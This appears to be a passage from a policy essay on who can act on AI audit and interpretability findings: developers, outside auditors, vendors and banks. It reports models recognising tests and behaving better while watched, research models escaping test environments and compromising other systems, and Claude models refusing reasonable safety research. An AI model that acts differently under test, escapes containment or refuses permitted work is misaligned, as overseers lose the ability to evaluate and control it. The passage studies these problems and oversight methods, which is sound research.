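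A shared reporting system could pass one report to many companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, gives reasons to take independent researchers' reports seriously: these researchers far outnumber the people a developer could employ, notice different things, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly to a new problem.

The developer can correct its next release but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. If the model falls under Article 53's open-source exemption, the developer doesn't have to inform downstream companies. A vendor might therefore learn of the fault only by reading the paper.

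If the bank's vendor built on this model and sees the paper, it can do more than anyone in the first case except the developer. It can immediately run the test messages, fit a probe to its own version, change its training data or instructions, and release a corrected assistant without asking anyone upstream. Fine-tuning may have rotated the published direction, so the vendor should not assume it still works unchanged. If the vendor built on a closed model, it can use only the test messages, and its model may not have the fault.

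The bank may not know which model its assistant uses. Without any access to internals, it could use its contract to require the vendor to name the base model and version, pass on known faults within a set number of days, and rerun the bank's tests after every change. Such a clause would help with both findings and give the vendor a reason to look out for papers about its model.

### Why auditors need other people to act

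In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) stresses that the information an audit produces doesn't guarantee accountability. Even an excellent audit changes nothing unless others understand the information and use it. A company can correct the fault, a customer can leave, a regulator can investigate, and a court can decide who is responsible.

Policy responses are rare too. Belfer Center researchers found records of policymakers taking up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Connecticut is trying to give companies a reason to seek audits. Under a law passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems, and Kalkar and colleagues note that verified companies can obtain supporting evidence for civil cases. The prospect of such evidence might persuade the bank's vendor to seek an audit more than an appeal to good practice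 would.

How much others can do with an audit also depends on its quality. Diakopoulos points out that a company can less easily dispute a finding when it can't attack the method. Access alone doesn't guarantee a sound method, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An auditor with full white-box access could still misread a feature or test a different version from the one customers use. A careful comparison of a thousand paired messages requires no access to the model's internals and may be much harder to dispute.

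Kalkar and colleagues want audit reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor couldn't assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a company can't improve its audit result by withholding access. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), a network of government institutes similarly asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand, trust and use their results.

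There appears to be no documented case of an outside finding about a closed model's internals changing a release, a contract or a rule. The nearest cases relied on other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute noticed from queries that Claude models refused reasonable safety research, and the next model refused less. Outside reviewers read about how OpenAI tested gpt-oss and got the company to change its methods. The extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues did reveal part of closed models' internals, but OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs in ways that gave outsiders less access.

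Rakuten's use of probes on Llama is a better example of a company acting on findings about a model's internals, but Rakuten hired Goodfire to solve Rakuten's own problem, and Llama's weights were public. The lack of cases involving closed models is weak evidence against auditors' usefulness, since hardly any auditors have had access to those models' internals. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may produce the first such case.

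### Where interpretability has the most leverage

Researchers disagree about who can do the most good with these methods. One argument for developers is that only they can find a fault, correct it in training and check the result. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, compares this to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that detects a wide range of problems. One correction by a developer can also reach every customer who moves to the new model.

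The best example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a team at its rival Google DeepMind cites in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). The paper describes why the team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it could measure progress. In the audit, the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model recognised the tests. In an experiment that only Anthropic could have run, researchers suppressed that recognition and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

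The weakness of relying on developers is that they also want to sell the model. Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that the people with the deepest access often have the strongest reason to show that a model is trustworthy. This biases which questions researchers ask and which results they emphasise, though Moller accuses nobody of inventing results. Anthropic published the unflattering figure for Sonnet 4.5, which counts against a cynical reading, but outsiders can't tell what any company has left out.

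Others put auditors first because a developer's private confidence in its model doesn't help a bank decide whether to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more isn't enough, since many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that customers, investors and insurers can use. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to act on the findings.

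The argument grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. GovAI notes that most outside evaluations have not covered developers' live internal systems. Cotra supports these roles for outsiders but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the science has few settled methods to audit against.

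Open-weight models let far more people act on a finding. The academic, the vendor and the bank can each find a fault, check it and correct their own copy, and no company can withdraw their access. Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics because much of it needs little computing power. Outsiders have learned much of what they know about probes, steering and SAEs from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

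Open weights let vendors correct a model themselves, but one vendor's correction doesn't automatically reach the others. If 1,000 vendors build on a faulty model and a tenth of them notice the paper and act, 900 products keep the fault. Open weights also give the same access to people who want to remove a model's safeguards, and they don't provide access to the closed models that worry safety researchers most.

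There is also a good case that decision-makers will rely mostly on tests of behaviour and written reasoning, whoever has access to a model's internals. These tests cost little to run, most parties can use them, and decision-makers understand the results. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince many people that a model is dangerous, whereas a recording of the model sabotaging its developer would. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which rested mainly on working attacks, fits this argument.

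The record of more ambitious methods supports the same conclusion. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody can compress a model of a terabyte or more into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the rare cases where danger often lies. They cite a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The researchers found neurons that seemed responsible for a task, but those neurons explained it less well when the task's format was changed slightly. Nanda and colleagues are less pessimistic but recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and adding complexity only when those fail.

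### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on how often models recognise tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction m of situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction r of tests. Its chance of misbehaving in a given test is

p = (1 − r) m

With m at 10 per cent and no recognition, about 30 tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If the model recognises 99 per cent of tests, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000. If researchers can suppress recognition to 50 per cent, 60 are enough. If the model recognises every test (r = 1), no number of tests will reveal the problem, because a deceptive model gives the same results as a well-behaved one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally studies whether observed behaviour can identify a model's underlying alignment.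 Better concealment by models therefore weakens the case for relying on behavioural tests and makes access to activations more valuable, whether developers or auditors have it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are less opposed to that access than their title suggests. They reject explaining models neuron by neuron, but favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Probes and steering work this way, and both need access to a model's internals. So Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Amodei about method, and their argument doesn't support limiting outsiders to queries. Nanda has moved in a similar direction. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", while arguing for a portfolio of methods.

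Amodei remains more ambitious. In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its noisy probe and incomplete SAE for Mythos Preview suggest that this goal is still some way off. In replies to Nanda and colleagues, one reader objected that judging research by its expected payoff steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Another answered that most progress comes from modest steps. If the ambitious programme succeeds, whoever holds the weights will gain a great deal, and the gap between developers and everyone else will widen.

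People also disagree about whether evidence from internals can persuade someone who didn't gather it. In a reply to Redwood Research's post, a reader agreed that early evidence would have to be behavioural but expected the two kinds of evidence to converge. Researchers could study a model's internals during open misbehaviour, then look for the same pattern when the misbehaviour is hidden. The post's author answered that internals could still be useful for other purposes. This seems right, since a developer can use an uncertain feature to choose which transcripts to read, but an auditor who wants a regulator to stop a release needs much stronger proof.

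It is harder to tell whether developers will act without outside pressure. The Belfer Center's figures cover findings by outsiders, and no comparable count exists for problems that developers find themselves. Amodei opposed mandatory "MRI" tests in 2025 because nobody knew what a law should require, and preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability. Anthropic has since promised to host embedded evaluators, but it did so voluntarily. If developers published how many internal findings led to a fix, a delay or no action, outsiders could better judge whether they act on what they find.

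The choice of which harms to prioritise matters just as much. Kalkar and colleagues criticise plans for outside verification that focus on catastrophic risks at a few large developers. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Most of those organisations probably face a problem like the bank's, and paired messages, a better document search and a good contract would help considerably. These measures would not expose a hidden objective in a model that a developer uses only internally. Someone with access to the model's activations would have to look for it and convince someone with the authority to stop the model.
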